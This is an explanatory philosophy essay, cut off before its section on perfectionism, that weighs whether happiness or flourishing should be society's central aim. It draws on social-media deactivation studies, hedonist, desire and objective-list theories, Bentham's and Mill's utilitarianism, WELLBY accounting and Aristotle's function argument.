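# Whether human flourishing or happiness should be the central aim of society and of future civilisation

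## What the question asks and the terms it needs

One long-standing view is that a society should aim at the happiness, or more broadly the flourishing, of its people, and that wealth, law and science matter for what they contribute to that end. The best-known defenders of this view are the utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. Their opponents argue that freedom, justice, knowledge or beauty matter even when they make no one's life better. The dispute bears on ordinary legislation and on what humanity should try to become over the coming centuries.

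Rules on social media bring several of these aims into conflict. During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*) recruited 2,246 Facebook users and offered about half of them, chosen at random, €80 to deactivate their accounts until voting was over. People who had simply left Facebook ended up feeling slightly better than the control group but were worse at recognising true political headlines. Their knowledge of sport and entertainment news did not change. Combining these results with those of earlier trials, Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations and lowered political knowledge by 0.09. A gain of 0.05 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

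American experiments also found improvements in mood. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found higher wellbeing but lower news knowledge after four weeks without Facebook. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who stayed away for six weeks with people who stayed away for one, and found that the longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These figures are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent rule for everyone, since the French volunteers were willing to leave for money and many probably expected to come back. Milder limits may have no effect. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) reports that asking young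 adults to keep to 30 minutes a day did not improve their wellbeing overall, though most did not comply.

France meanwhile tried compulsion for children when its parliament barred under-15s from social media in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August. According to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the Council accepted the protection of minors as a legitimate aim but found that the ban restricted freedom of expression disproportionately, because it covered every platform regardless of its features or risks and took no account of the individual child. ABC News' *France’s top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms* (2026) reports that President Macron told his prime minister to draft a version that would survive review.

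Suppose the small effects are real and a legislature could secure them for a whole population by closing the platforms. Its citizens would be a little more content, a little less informed, and less free. Whether the legislature should do it depends on what it should ultimately be trying to achieve, so better measurement would not settle the question.

### Value for its own sake, and value for someone

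A critic of the closure might argue that voters need political knowledge because badly informed electorates choose bad governments, which make people miserable. On this argument, knowledge has instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else. Another critic might hold that understanding one's own society is worth having even if nothing further comes of it. On this view, knowledge has final value, which is value for its own sake. What a society should aim at is a question about final value. People can disagree completely about the answer and still agree on nearly every policy, because the things they value usually occur together. Education, for example, tends to make people better informed and to make their lives go better. The disagreement shows only when one good has to be given up for another.

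Philosophers use "wellbeing", or "welfare", for what is ultimately good for the individual whose life it is. Other things might be good without being good for anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness although it does the painting no good. Anyone who thinks a universe containing only that painting would be better than an empty one believes in a value that benefits no one.

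In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore doubted that "good for me" means anything different from "good". He argued that calling a pleasure good for me can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "it is good that she has this pleasure" is a remark about the world, like "it is good that the Vermeer exists", and leaves out the fact that the pleasure benefits her.

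### Three theories of wellbeing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of what is good for a person into three groups, and most later writers have kept his division.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain. They understand both words broadly, so the satisfaction of finishing a proof counts as pleasure and boredom counts as mild pain. On this view, health, money and friends are good for a person to the extent that they improve her experience. A full hedonist also claims that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone who thought pleasure was good because it fulfils human nature would recommend the same life for a different reason. In the Facebook case, a hedonist counts the users' better mood as a benefit to them, and counts the lost knowledge as a harm only if it later makes somebody feel worse.

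Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. This requires the world to be as the person wants it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied. If a father wants his daughter to be safe, her safety is good for him even while he wrongly believes that she has drowned. Many desire theorists count only what people would want if they were well informed, or give wants about life as a whole priority over passing urges. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that people valued Facebook less after a month without it, so a desire theorist has to decide whether the earlier or the later valuation is the better guide to what was good for them.

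Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common examples, and pleasure is usually included too. Some theorists don't explain further why these things are good. Others are perfectionists, who say that they are good because they develop human capacities. If knowledge is on the list, the French volunteers lost something when they spent less time on political news and ended up knowing less of it, even those who never missed it. That loss would not by itself justify forcing them to read the news, since the list can also include running one's own life.

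This division is convenient but imperfect. In *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, Clark objects that it omits whole theories, such as L. W. Sumner's view that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life that does not rest on a basic mistake about that life. He adds that "objective list" is a catch-all for theories that fit nowhere else, and that some views fit more than one family, such as the view that a life goes well when a person enjoys things worth enjoying. The three families are still useful for classifying most of the arguments about happiness as a social aim, though not every philosopher fits neatly into one.

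### Happiness, satisfaction with life and flourishing

To measure wellbeing, Arceneaux and colleagues asked people to rate seven feelings over the past two weeks, including joy, anxiety and loneliness, and to answer one question about satisfaction with life. They averaged all eight answers. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the average combines how people feel with how satisfied they are with their lives, and the two can diverge.

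Happiness, in the sense most useful here, is a state of mind in which pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. Satisfaction with life is a person's judgement of how her life is going, which surveys usually record as a life evaluation, a score from 0 to 10. A surgeon in the worst year of her training may be tired and anxious on most days and still give her life a 9, while her brother may be cheerful on most days and give his a 5 because he had expected to do more. Clark counts at least four things that philosophers have meant by "happiness": tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with life, and a stable emotional condition.

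Flourishing means living and functioning well as a human being, and it includes goods such as friendship, knowledge and virtue. The word translates the Greek *eudaimonia*, which older translations confusingly render as "happiness". A man who is delighted with his marriage because he doesn't know that his wife despises him is happy and would report high satisfaction, but most people who speak of flourishing would deny that he is flourishing, at least in that part of his life. Some psychologists have sided with them. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, proposed that the field study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment instead of happiness alone.

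### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says that happiness should be the aim of society usually holds four views: a view of what wellbeing is, the view that only wellbeing is valuable for its own sake, a view of how to add wellbeing up across people, and the view that the state, or a whole civilisation, should try to produce it. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

A hedonist about wellbeing thinks that only pleasant experience is good for people. She may also think that a world with wild forests is better than one without them, even if nobody ever sees the trees. She would then be a pluralist about value, since she recognises more than one final value and does not think they reduce to a single one.

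She rejects welfarism, the view that only wellbeing has final value, so that individuals' wellbeing alone determines how good a state of the world is. A welfarist must say that if everyone fares as well in one world as in another, the two worlds are equally good, whatever else differs between them. He must therefore deny that the lonely Vermeer improves its universe, and he has trouble justifying deserved punishment that benefits nobody. But he need not be a hedonist. A welfarist who accepts an objective list will want society to promote friendship and knowledge for the sake of the people who have them.

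Adding up people's wellbeing raises its own difficulties. Suppose two people could stand at 9 and 3 on some scale of wellbeing, or both at 6. Utilitarians who care only about the total are indifferent, since the totals are equal. Prioritarians, who think a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it, prefer the equal outcome. Both accept the Pareto principle, which says that one situation is socially better than another if everyone is better off in it. Economists often use a stronger version, which requires only that someone gains and nobody loses. Applying the principle doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. This gives it wide appeal but limits its use, because almost every real policy has losers. Closing Instagram, for example, would probably leave many people worse off. In an exploratory analysis of their Instagram experiment, run before the 2020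 American election, Allcott and colleagues traced the improvement from leaving the platform to women under 25, but a closure would take the platform away from every user.

The last claim concerns pursuit. Clark stresses that an account of what is good for people does not by itself settle what a state should do. That also depends on which other values are at stake and on how what is right depends on what is good. For example, the state might have to maximise the good, bring everyone up to a minimum, or promote the good only within the limits of people's rights. A philosopher could hold a demanding view of the good life and still think the state must not push anyone towards it. In practice, too, a government might produce more happiness by aiming at employment or honest courts than by aiming at happiness, just as people who try hard to enjoy themselves often fail because enjoyment tends to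 come from absorption in something else.

It also matters whether happiness is supposed to be the sole aim or a central one. If it is the sole aim, everything else is valuable only as a means to happiness, if at all, and one clear case in which a society would be right to accept less happiness for the sake of something else refutes the view. A reader who would keep the platforms open, accepting a slightly lower mood for a better-informed public even if the knowledge never made anyone happier, has rejected happiness as the sole aim. She may still think happiness is the most important of several aims. That position is much harder to refute with examples, but it is also less informative, because its defenders still have to say how much happiness weighs against the other aims, and many never do.

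### A short history

Aristotle gave the question its classic form in the fourth century BC. He reasoned that people want money and health for the sake of something further, and that there must be some end they want for itself. He called this end *eudaimonia* and argued, from the characteristic activity of human beings, that it is a life of reason and virtue. Christianity, broadly speaking, kept happiness as the final goal but moved it to the afterlife, and made virtue the task on earth.

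Happiness in this life returned as a goal with the Enlightenment. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson argued that the best action is the one that produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, which turned a question about how to live into a standard for whole societies. Jeremy Bentham made it the test of legislation in 1789. Nineteenth-century economists largely worked within this tradition. Most believed that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would measure pleasure.

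In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins attacked the foundation of this work. He argued that economists can observe that a person prefers one thing to another, but cannot scientifically establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. On his view, an economist cannot say scientifically whether two families with £50,000 each are together better off than one with £80,000 and one with £20,000. His argument left open whether happiness is what matters, but it led economists to turn from pleasure to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. This shift does much to explain why desire theories of wellbeing became so prominent. For policies with winners and losers, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a substitute test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay.

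A rise in national income roughly passes that test, whoever receives the money. After the Second World War, governments came to treat income per head as the main sign of a country's success. Simon Kuznets, who developed the American accounts in the 1930s to study booms and slumps, had warned that little can be inferred about a nation's welfare from its national income. National income counts a pound the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one, and it leaves out whatever people do not buy and sell.

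In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin returned to people's own reports of their happiness, and reported that Americans had become no happier since the Second World War despite decades of growth. From the 1980s the psychologist Edward Diener and others worked out how to measure such feelings and what affects them, and economists gradually joined them, using large population surveys. Robbins's objection still applies to this work, because anyone who averages the answers has to assume that one person's 7 out of 10 means much the same as another's.

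## The case for happiness as the single aim

Averaging people's answers about their happiness is useful only if happiness is worth pursuing. People who defend happiness as the single aim often start by asking what makes other things good. Most people would say health is good because illness feels awful. In *The Case for Wellbeing*, the economists Layard and De Neve (2023) think people can give similar answers about most other goods, such as income, freedom and peace, and that the questioning stops only when it reaches feelings. They think nobody can give a reason why feelings matter, because it is self-evident that they do.

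This is a good argument that happiness is one of the final values, but a weaker argument that it is the only one. A woman may also want to know how the universe began for no further reason, and may still want to know after hearing that the answer will depress her. Anyone who thinks happiness is the only final value has to explain why such cases don't count against that view.

### Bentham's sum

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure, the "two sovereign masters" of mankind, determine both what people do and what they ought to do. His principle of utility holds that an action is right when it tends to add more to the community's happiness than it takes away, and he explicitly applied it to government measures. He regarded the community as a fictitious body made up of its members, so its interest was the sum of theirs. On this view,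 a minister who defends a war for the glory of the nation must show whose lives it will make happier.

Bentham thought a first principle could not be proved, because a chain of proofs has to start somewhere, so he challenged his opponents instead. He asked anyone who judges by her own sentiment whether it binds everyone else, or whether each person's sentiment is a standard for that person alone. He thought the first answer was despotic and the second left people who disagree with nothing to discuss. This is a fair challenge to anyone who offers only disapproval, but it is weaker against an opponent with a rival principle, such as that a society should promote knowledge as well as happiness. Bentham also asked anyone who combines utility with something else how far she would follow each, and why no further. Later utilitarians built a separate argument on that question.

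The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* gives a procedure for applying the principle. A legislator takes one person whom a measure affects and lists the pleasures and pains it will give her, judging each by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. He adds the later pleasures and pains that these will cause, subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure, and does the same for everyone else affected. Suppose a town is deciding whether to license an evening fair. Three hundred visitors would each enjoy three hours at an intensity of 2, and forty neighbours would each lose five hours' sleep at an intensity of −4. The visitors would gain 1,800 units and the neighbours would lose 800, so the town should license the fair.

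Bentham wanted legislators to keep this calculation in view, though he did not expect them to work through it before every vote. He thought their judgements would become more exact the more closely they followed it. But the chapter contains no unit of intensity, so a real official would have no way to arrive at the 2 and the −4.

### The sum in modern form

Layard and De Neve use survey answers in place of Bentham's missing unit. They start from two principles: everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and a situation is better if one person's wellbeing rises and nobody else's falls. If *W*ᵢ is the wellbeing of person *i*, the simplest measure of social welfare that satisfies both is the sum over everyone:

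*S* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ

Most policies have effects over many years, so they also add across time, and give wellbeing slightly less weight the further off it is. If δ is the yearly discount rate, they multiply wellbeing *t* years from now by (1 − δ)ᵗ:

*S*\* = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ *W*ᵢₜ

A policy is worth adopting if it increases this total. Layard and De Neve discount future wellbeing at 1.5% a year, which they give as the official British rate. At that rate, a point of wellbeing counts as 0.86 of a point if it comes in ten years, 0.47 in fifty and 0.22 in a hundred.

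They discount only because the future is uncertain. The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick likewise insisted in *Methods of Ethics* that a later good may count for less because it is less certain, but never merely because it is later. Taken literally, then, a rate of 1.5% means that a benefit planned for a century from now has only about a 22% chance of arriving. Someone who thinks the chance is better should use a lower rate, which makes a very large difference over long periods. According to Layard and De Neve, economists usually discount future income by at least 3.5% a year, mainly because they expect people to be richer by then and to gain less from each extra pound. At 3.5%, a pound in a hundred years counts for less than 3p.

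The unit of these sums is the WELLBY, short for wellbeing-year: one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. Imagine two programmes that cost the same. The first offers therapy to 1,000 people and raises their satisfaction by 0.8 of a point for two years, which makes 1,600 WELLBYs. The second improves a bus service for 5,000 people and raises their satisfaction by 0.1 of a point for four years, which makes 2,000. The bus service wins, and discounting at 1.5% does not change the order. (Layard and De Neve count WELLBYs per person born, so a policy earns no credit for increasing the number of births.)

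A WELLBY measures how people judge their lives, but the argument for caring about it was about how they feel. Layard and De Neve prefer satisfaction to momentary pleasure largely for practical reasons, since researchers can measure it with one question and it covers more than a day or two. But a surgeon who rates her life at 9 in the worst year of her training adds nine points to that year's total, however bad she felt.

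The simple sum ranks two people at 8 and 2 level with two people at 5 and 5, since both pairs total 10. For prioritarians, who prefer the equal pair, Layard and De Neve write social welfare as

*S* = Σᵢ *f*(*W*ᵢ)

where *f* rises as wellbeing rises, but by less for each further point. The square root is one function of this kind. The square roots of 8 and 2 are about 2.83 and 1.41, which add up to 4.24. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, and two of those make 4.47, so the equal outcome is now ahead.

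The choice of *f* can reverse a practical decision. Suppose the therapy patients start at 3 out of 10 and the bus passengers at 7. Raising one patient from 3 to 3.8 increases the square root by about 0.217, while raising one passenger from 7 to 7.1 increases it by about 0.019. Over all the people and years, the therapy comes to about 435 and the bus service to about 377, so the therapy is now the better choice. Layard and De Neve suggest comparing the plain sums first and then checking how far the answer changes under different versions of *f*. They accept that science cannot settle which version is right. Someone who uses the square root still counts only wellbeing but no longer aims for the largest total. She will accept a smaller total for the sake of equality, and would prefer two people at 5 to one at 8 and one at 2.5.

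### The oyster and Mill's higher pleasures

All these formulas treat wellbeing as a quantity, and for Bentham the quantity is pleasure. Roger Crisp tests Bentham's view with a thought experiment in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing. A soul waiting to be born can choose either a very fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, or 8,000 in total, and the oyster's life contains 0.01 units a year. Bentham's view then favours the oyster if it lives longer than 800,000 years, and if its pleasure were even fainter, the oyster would still come out ahead given a long enough life.

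Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Crisp does not think this refutes Bentham, and some people would choose the oyster's life. In their favour, nobody can picture 800,000 years, so the sense that faint pleasures could never add up to a good life may be a failure of imagination. But a person can agree that the oyster would have more pleasure and still prefer a human life in which she loves people and understands things. If her choice is reasonable, a civilisation would also have reason to choose a shorter, fuller future over an immensely long one of dim contentment, even though the longer one contains more pleasure.

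Thomas Carlyle called the hedonism in utilitarianism a philosophy of swine, because it treated all pleasures as equal. John Stuart Mill, who had grown up among Bentham's followers, replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures would choose one over any amount of the other, even when it brings more discontent, then it is the higher pleasure. Mill thought such people clearly prefer a life that uses the mind, the imagination and the moral feelings. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

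The standard objection is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist. If a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, then quality reduces to quantity, and a long enough oyster life will eventually contain more pleasure. If it is better for some other reason, such as its nobility, then something besides pleasure is valuable. Crisp thinks Mill could answer that nobility makes an experience more pleasant and that only the pleasantness counts, but he wonders why Mill did not simply say that nobility is good. Mill's own explanation of the judges' choice strengthens the objection. He attributed their unwillingness to become fools mainly to a sense of dignity, and a person who refuses a more contented life out of dignity does not seem to be choosing the more pleasant one. Mill replied that such a person gives up contentment, not happiness, but this reply depends on counting dignity as part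 of happiness.

It is also hard for the higher pleasures to fail Mill's test. People who know both kinds of pleasure often drift towards the lower, but Mill said they had already lost the capacity for the higher, which disqualifies them as judges. And because he held that no amount of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one, a government that followed him strictly would have to fund one more poetry reading rather than any number of summer fairs.

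Layard and De Neve reject the idea of higher pleasures. They think Mill confused means with ends. In their view, a sense of purpose tends to make a person happier and virtue makes other people happier, but a society should be judged by how happy its people are, whatever the source of their happiness. This is more consistent than Mill's position, but anyone who takes happiness to be pleasure must then accept that an oyster's life, with only faint pleasure, would be better than a full human life if it lasted long enough.

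### Mill's proof

Mill conceded that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, but he thought considerations could still support one, and he argued for happiness in three steps. First, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Second, each person desires her own happiness, so her happiness is a good to her, and the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Third, people desire nothing else for its own sake, so happiness is the only good.

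Mill's first step seems to rely on an ambiguity in the word "desirable". Seeing a thing proves that it is visible, because "visible" means able to be seen. But Mill needs "desirable" to mean worth desiring, and people desire many things that are not, such as cigarettes. In his defence, he offered desire only as evidence, and it would be strange to propose as the goal of life something that nobody had ever wanted. The same evidence would then also support anything else that people want for its own sake.

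Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, found the gap in the second step, where Mill had to show that each individual ought to aim at the happiness of all. Even if each person desires her own happiness, it does not follow that anyone desires the happiness of all. Bentham faced a similar difficulty, because if pleasure and pain govern everything a person does, it is unclear why she should care about other people's pleasure.

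In the third step, Mill acknowledged that some people want virtue, money or fame for their own sake, and he had to account for this. He argued that a miser first wants money for what it buys, but through long association comes to want the money itself, and having it becomes part of his happiness. He thought virtue becomes part of a good person's happiness in the same way. But he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and neither money nor virtue is a pleasure, though a person may take pleasure in both. If happiness can include virtue itself, Mill's view is close to an objective list theory.

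To close this gap he claimed that desiring a thing and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same psychological fact under two names. A father who buys life insurance is a counterexample. He may enjoy thinking about his children's security, but he wants them to be secure after his death, when he will feel nothing. Sidgwick also denied that pleasure is the only thing people desire.

### Sidgwick's repair

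Sidgwick thought Mill's conclusion was right and looked for better grounds. He searched for principles that remain evident after careful reflection. He excluded "I ought to keep my promises", which may be true but needs a justification. He accepted that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and added that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at some part of it. Together, these two principles fill the gap in Mill's second step by giving each person a reason to care about everyone's good, whether or not she desires it.

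They leave open what that good is. On this question, Sidgwick considered the opposing view fairly. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction, or poverty and freedom to luxury as a servant, and not because he expects to feel better. Sidgwick noticed that such a man would think he had chosen wrongly if the "truth" turned out to be false, even though his experience would have been the same. So he values a relation between his mind and the world, which no pleasant state of consciousness can replace. Robert Nozick later used the same preference as the basis for the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person likes.

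Sidgwick nevertheless decided that truth and freedom are not valuable in themselves. When he considered them calmly, apart from any effect on conscious beings, he could not see that they mattered. He also thought that ordinary opinion honours such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. People admired science most, he said, when it had proved useful, complained of wasted effort when it seemed useless, and argued about experiments on live animals almost entirely in terms of benefit and suffering.

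The first reason does little to persuade someone who reflects just as calmly and reaches the opposite view, as Sidgwick knew several cultivated people did. The second shows that happiness matters a great deal to how people value knowledge. But someone who valued both happiness and knowledge for their own sake would also honour useful science more, because it provides happiness as well as knowledge.

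Sidgwick also explained why so many people resist his conclusion. They hear "pleasure" and think of the coarser kinds, or hear "happiness" and assume each person should look after his own. Also, many of the best pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure. He therefore expected people to be happier if they pursued truth, beauty and freedom for their own sakes, and used happiness only to decide how far each pursuit should go. A society that aimed at happiness would have good reason to teach its children that truth matters in itself. The common belief that it does is therefore weak evidence against Sidgwick, since he would expect people to hold it anyway. It is not evidence for him either, because people would also hold it if truth did matter in itself.

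### What evolution can explain away

Sidgwick thought it seemed rational to promote everyone's good, but just as rational for a person to put her own good first, and he could not decide between the two when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) proposed an evolutionary solution in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Ancestors who favoured themselves and their children left more descendants whether or not this was right, so the feeling that it is right is poor evidence that it is. Concern for strangers usually made survival less likely, so natural selection does not explain why anyone believes that a stranger's good matters equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that people reach this belief by reasoning, and that it deserves more trust.

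Crisp objected that evolution would not produce egoism either. It would favour care for relatives, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested when he joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, answered that looking after oneself nearly always helps one's genes, because a person who stays alive can have more children and help the ones she has, while sacrificing oneself for strangers seldom helps them. They called their argument persuasive but not decisive. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from an earlier paper of theirs, came to see egoism as the more vulnerable of the two, though his revised views, including those on disagreement between philosophers, also made him more sceptical.

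A more damaging objection concerns pain. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that the belief that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until someone says what is good for people. Utilitarians say that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since an animal that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. Kahane reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer conceded the point, but replied that if every theory of wellbeing is open to this objection, it gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. He compares this to people who disagree about what makes their cult leader great and then learn that they were all brainwashed. They should stop believing that he is great rather than resume the argument about why.

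A hedonist can answer that she knows pain is bad from feeling it, not from an inherited intuition. That seems right to many people, and it would separate the belief that pain is bad from the belief that family comes first. Kahane's dilemma is meant to block this answer, because any defence that saves the belief about pain may also save some of the beliefs in partiality that the argument was supposed to remove. Even if the hedonist's answer succeeds, it establishes only that pain is bad. Someone who believes that knowledge and friendship are also good for people can accept everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about strangers and promote those goods impartially too. Their argument therefore gives much stronger support to counting everyone equally than to counting only happiness.

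### Whether coherent decisions need one goal

Layard and De Neve's other main argument is that a government needs a single aim to choose between policies that serve different goals. If one policy is better for health and another is better for freedom, they argue, a government with several goals has no way to choose unless it can measure both on a common scale. It could combine its goals in a weighted index, but they think only a single objective could determine the weights. Sidgwick argued similarly that anyone who rejects happiness as the common end needs some other principle for comparing truth with beauty, and both with happiness, and he could not find one that he thought worth serious consideration.

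A government can pursue several goods and still decide coherently, as long as its ranking of the options is consistent, so that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each good a fixed weight always produces such a ranking, because each option gets a single total score and the options can be ordered by their totals. Suppose a point of happiness counts as 1 and a point of public knowledge as 0.5. A policy that scores 6 on happiness and 4 on knowledge gets 8, and one that scores 5 and 7 gets 8.5, so the second is better.

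Layard and De Neve would ask where the 0.5 came from. It can come from a judgement about the relative importance of the two goods. Crisp observes that people weigh goods in this way when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends and family. Perhaps they do it by imagining how each life would feel, but the argument needed to show that they must, and it doesn't. Layard and De Neve also rely on such a judgement when they choose *f*, which sets how much more a point counts for someone at 3 than for someone at 7. The goal of wellbeing does not determine that weight, which is why they call the choice normative. If judgement can set the weights between people, it can also set them between goods.

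The need for consistency also doesn't show that the single goal should be happiness. A king who ranked every policy by how tall a pyramid it would produce would be consistent. Layard and De Neve choose happiness because they think its value is self-evident, so their case for it rests on that claim.

The argument for a single aim has force against people who want several goals but do not say how much each one matters. A minister with unstated weights can change them afterwards to justify what she already wanted to do. A pluralist can answer this worry by publishing her weights and keeping to them. The argument also counts against pluralists who think some goods cannot be compared, since they will sometimes have no ranking to offer.

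### Selfishness and excessive demands

Some critics fear that a society devoted to happiness would teach people to pursue only their own. Mill thought this misread utilitarianism. Its standard is the happiness of everyone affected, and a person must be as impartial between herself and others as a disinterested spectator would be. Layard and De Neve add that each person's happiness depends heavily on how other people behave, so a society of selfish people would do badly by its own standard. These replies succeed logically, but they don't settle the psychological question of whether citizens who constantly heard that happiness is what matters would become more self-absorbed. If they did, utilitarians would have a reason to say it less often.

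Impartiality leads to the opposite complaint, that the standard is too demanding. If a stranger's happiness counts as much as her own, a person should give up her evenings and most of her income whenever they would do more good elsewhere. Mill replied that critics had confused the standard of right action with the motive for it. He thought people rightly do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty. He also thought only about one person in a thousand ever has the power to benefit the public on a large scale, so everyone else can attend to the few people around them. Sidgwick agreed that each person should mainly help those close to her, even for the sake of the general good.

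Part of Mill's reply no longer holds. In 1863 an ordinary clerk could do little for people on another continent, but a clerk today can send them money in a minute, so Mill's exception for rare public benefactors now covers most people in rich countries. Layard and De Neve are less reassuring than Mill. They think it is wrong to fail to help people as well as to hurt them, and admit that it is hard to say how much of their own happiness people should give up.

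Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the demand in full. They discuss Derek Parfit's case of a shipwrecked person who can save either herself or a stranger who has longer to live. Parfit thought she would have a strong reason to save herself and only a weak moral reason against it. They reply that the moral reason looks weak only from her own point of view, since the stranger has even more to lose. Their position is consistent, but most people will find it easier to doubt the theory than to believe that she ought to give up her life for the stranger.

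The objection has less force against happiness as the aim of a government, which already has a duty to consider everyone under its authority and can spread the cost through taxes, so that nobody has to decide each month how much to give away. But the objection regains its force once people in other countries count. Layard and De Neve hold that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. On that assumption, a rich country that counted everyone equally would send abroad much of what it now spends on its own comfort. Their formula adds up the wellbeing of "the population". If that means one country's population, they need a reason for leaving out everyone else, and the principle that each person counts equally does not provide one.

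## The case for flourishing as a set of objective goods

A government could count everyone equally and still be wrong about what makes their lives go well. Suppose a girl leaves school at ten to keep house for her brothers. She grows up cheerful, marries the man her father chooses and never learns to read. If she enjoys her life as much as her brothers enjoy theirs, a hedonist must say her life is going just as well. Many people would disagree, because she has missed out on an education and a real say in her future. They think a society should aim for people to live well, and that happiness is only part of that.

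What people want for those they love seems to support this view, but hedonists can explain it too. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) quotes the philosopher Guy Fletcher's observation that people usually name several things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, and do not assume that these all reduce to one. A mother who cared only about her children's happiness would name much the same things, however, since they tend to make people happy. Defenders of flourishing need an argument that hedonists cannot explain so easily, and the best-known one is Aristotle's.

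### Aristotle's function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that nearly everyone agrees to call the highest good *eudaimonia*, but that this is a platitude until somebody explains what the word stands for. To explain it, he asked what human beings characteristically do:

1. If a thing has a function, meaning a characteristic activity, its good lies in performing that function well. A flute-player's good, as a flute-player, lies in playing well.
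2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. The function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves an active life guided by reason.
4. Performing a function well means performing it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
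5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. It must also fill a complete life, since "one swallow does not make a summer".

Aristotle wrote this partly for legislators. He regarded politics as the master art, which decides even what citizens should study, and he concluded that its aim must be the human good. He saw that good as something people do, so a city cannot simply hand it out, though it can supply what that good depends on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* explains, he thought that people without friends, money or power get few chances to act well.

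The claim that human beings have a function is weak. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021) reconstructs the support for it as two claims, that it would be absurd for craftsmen to have functions if human beings have none, and absurd for the body's organs to have functions if the whole person has none. But a carpenter has a function because people want furniture, and an eye has one because it serves the body. On most modern views, human beings do not serve anything larger. A defender can claim instead that human beings have a typical way of living, as wolves do, but then has trouble with the requirement that it be peculiar to them. Some activities peculiar to human beings, such as forging banknotes, are not good. Reasoning may not be peculiar to them, since Reichlin thinks some other animals show high levels of rational agency, and nobody would value reasoning less on learning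 that chimpanzees do it too.

A more serious objection concerns the step from human nature to human good. According to *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005), P. Glassen argued in 1957 that Aristotle set out to discover what is good *for* a human being, but his argument seems to establish only what *a good human being* is. A good guard dog attacks armed burglars, which may be very bad for the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that a man can agree that a good human being would be virtuous and still insist that his own good lies in pleasure, power or honour.

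Aristotle gives this man a better answer in the rest of the book, where he describes virtuous and vicious lives in detail and leaves readers to consider which they would rather live. These descriptions do support his conclusion, but the support comes from judgements about lives, which people can make without any theory of human function. He was also addressing readers who had already grown up with good habits.

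Aristotle's conclusion also leaves legislators uncertain what to promote. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, describes a long dispute over whether the human good consists in exercising the single best virtue, which many take to be theoretical wisdom, or all the virtues together. A city that took the second view would try to produce brave soldiers and fair judges as well as philosophers.

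### Perfectionism and lists of goods

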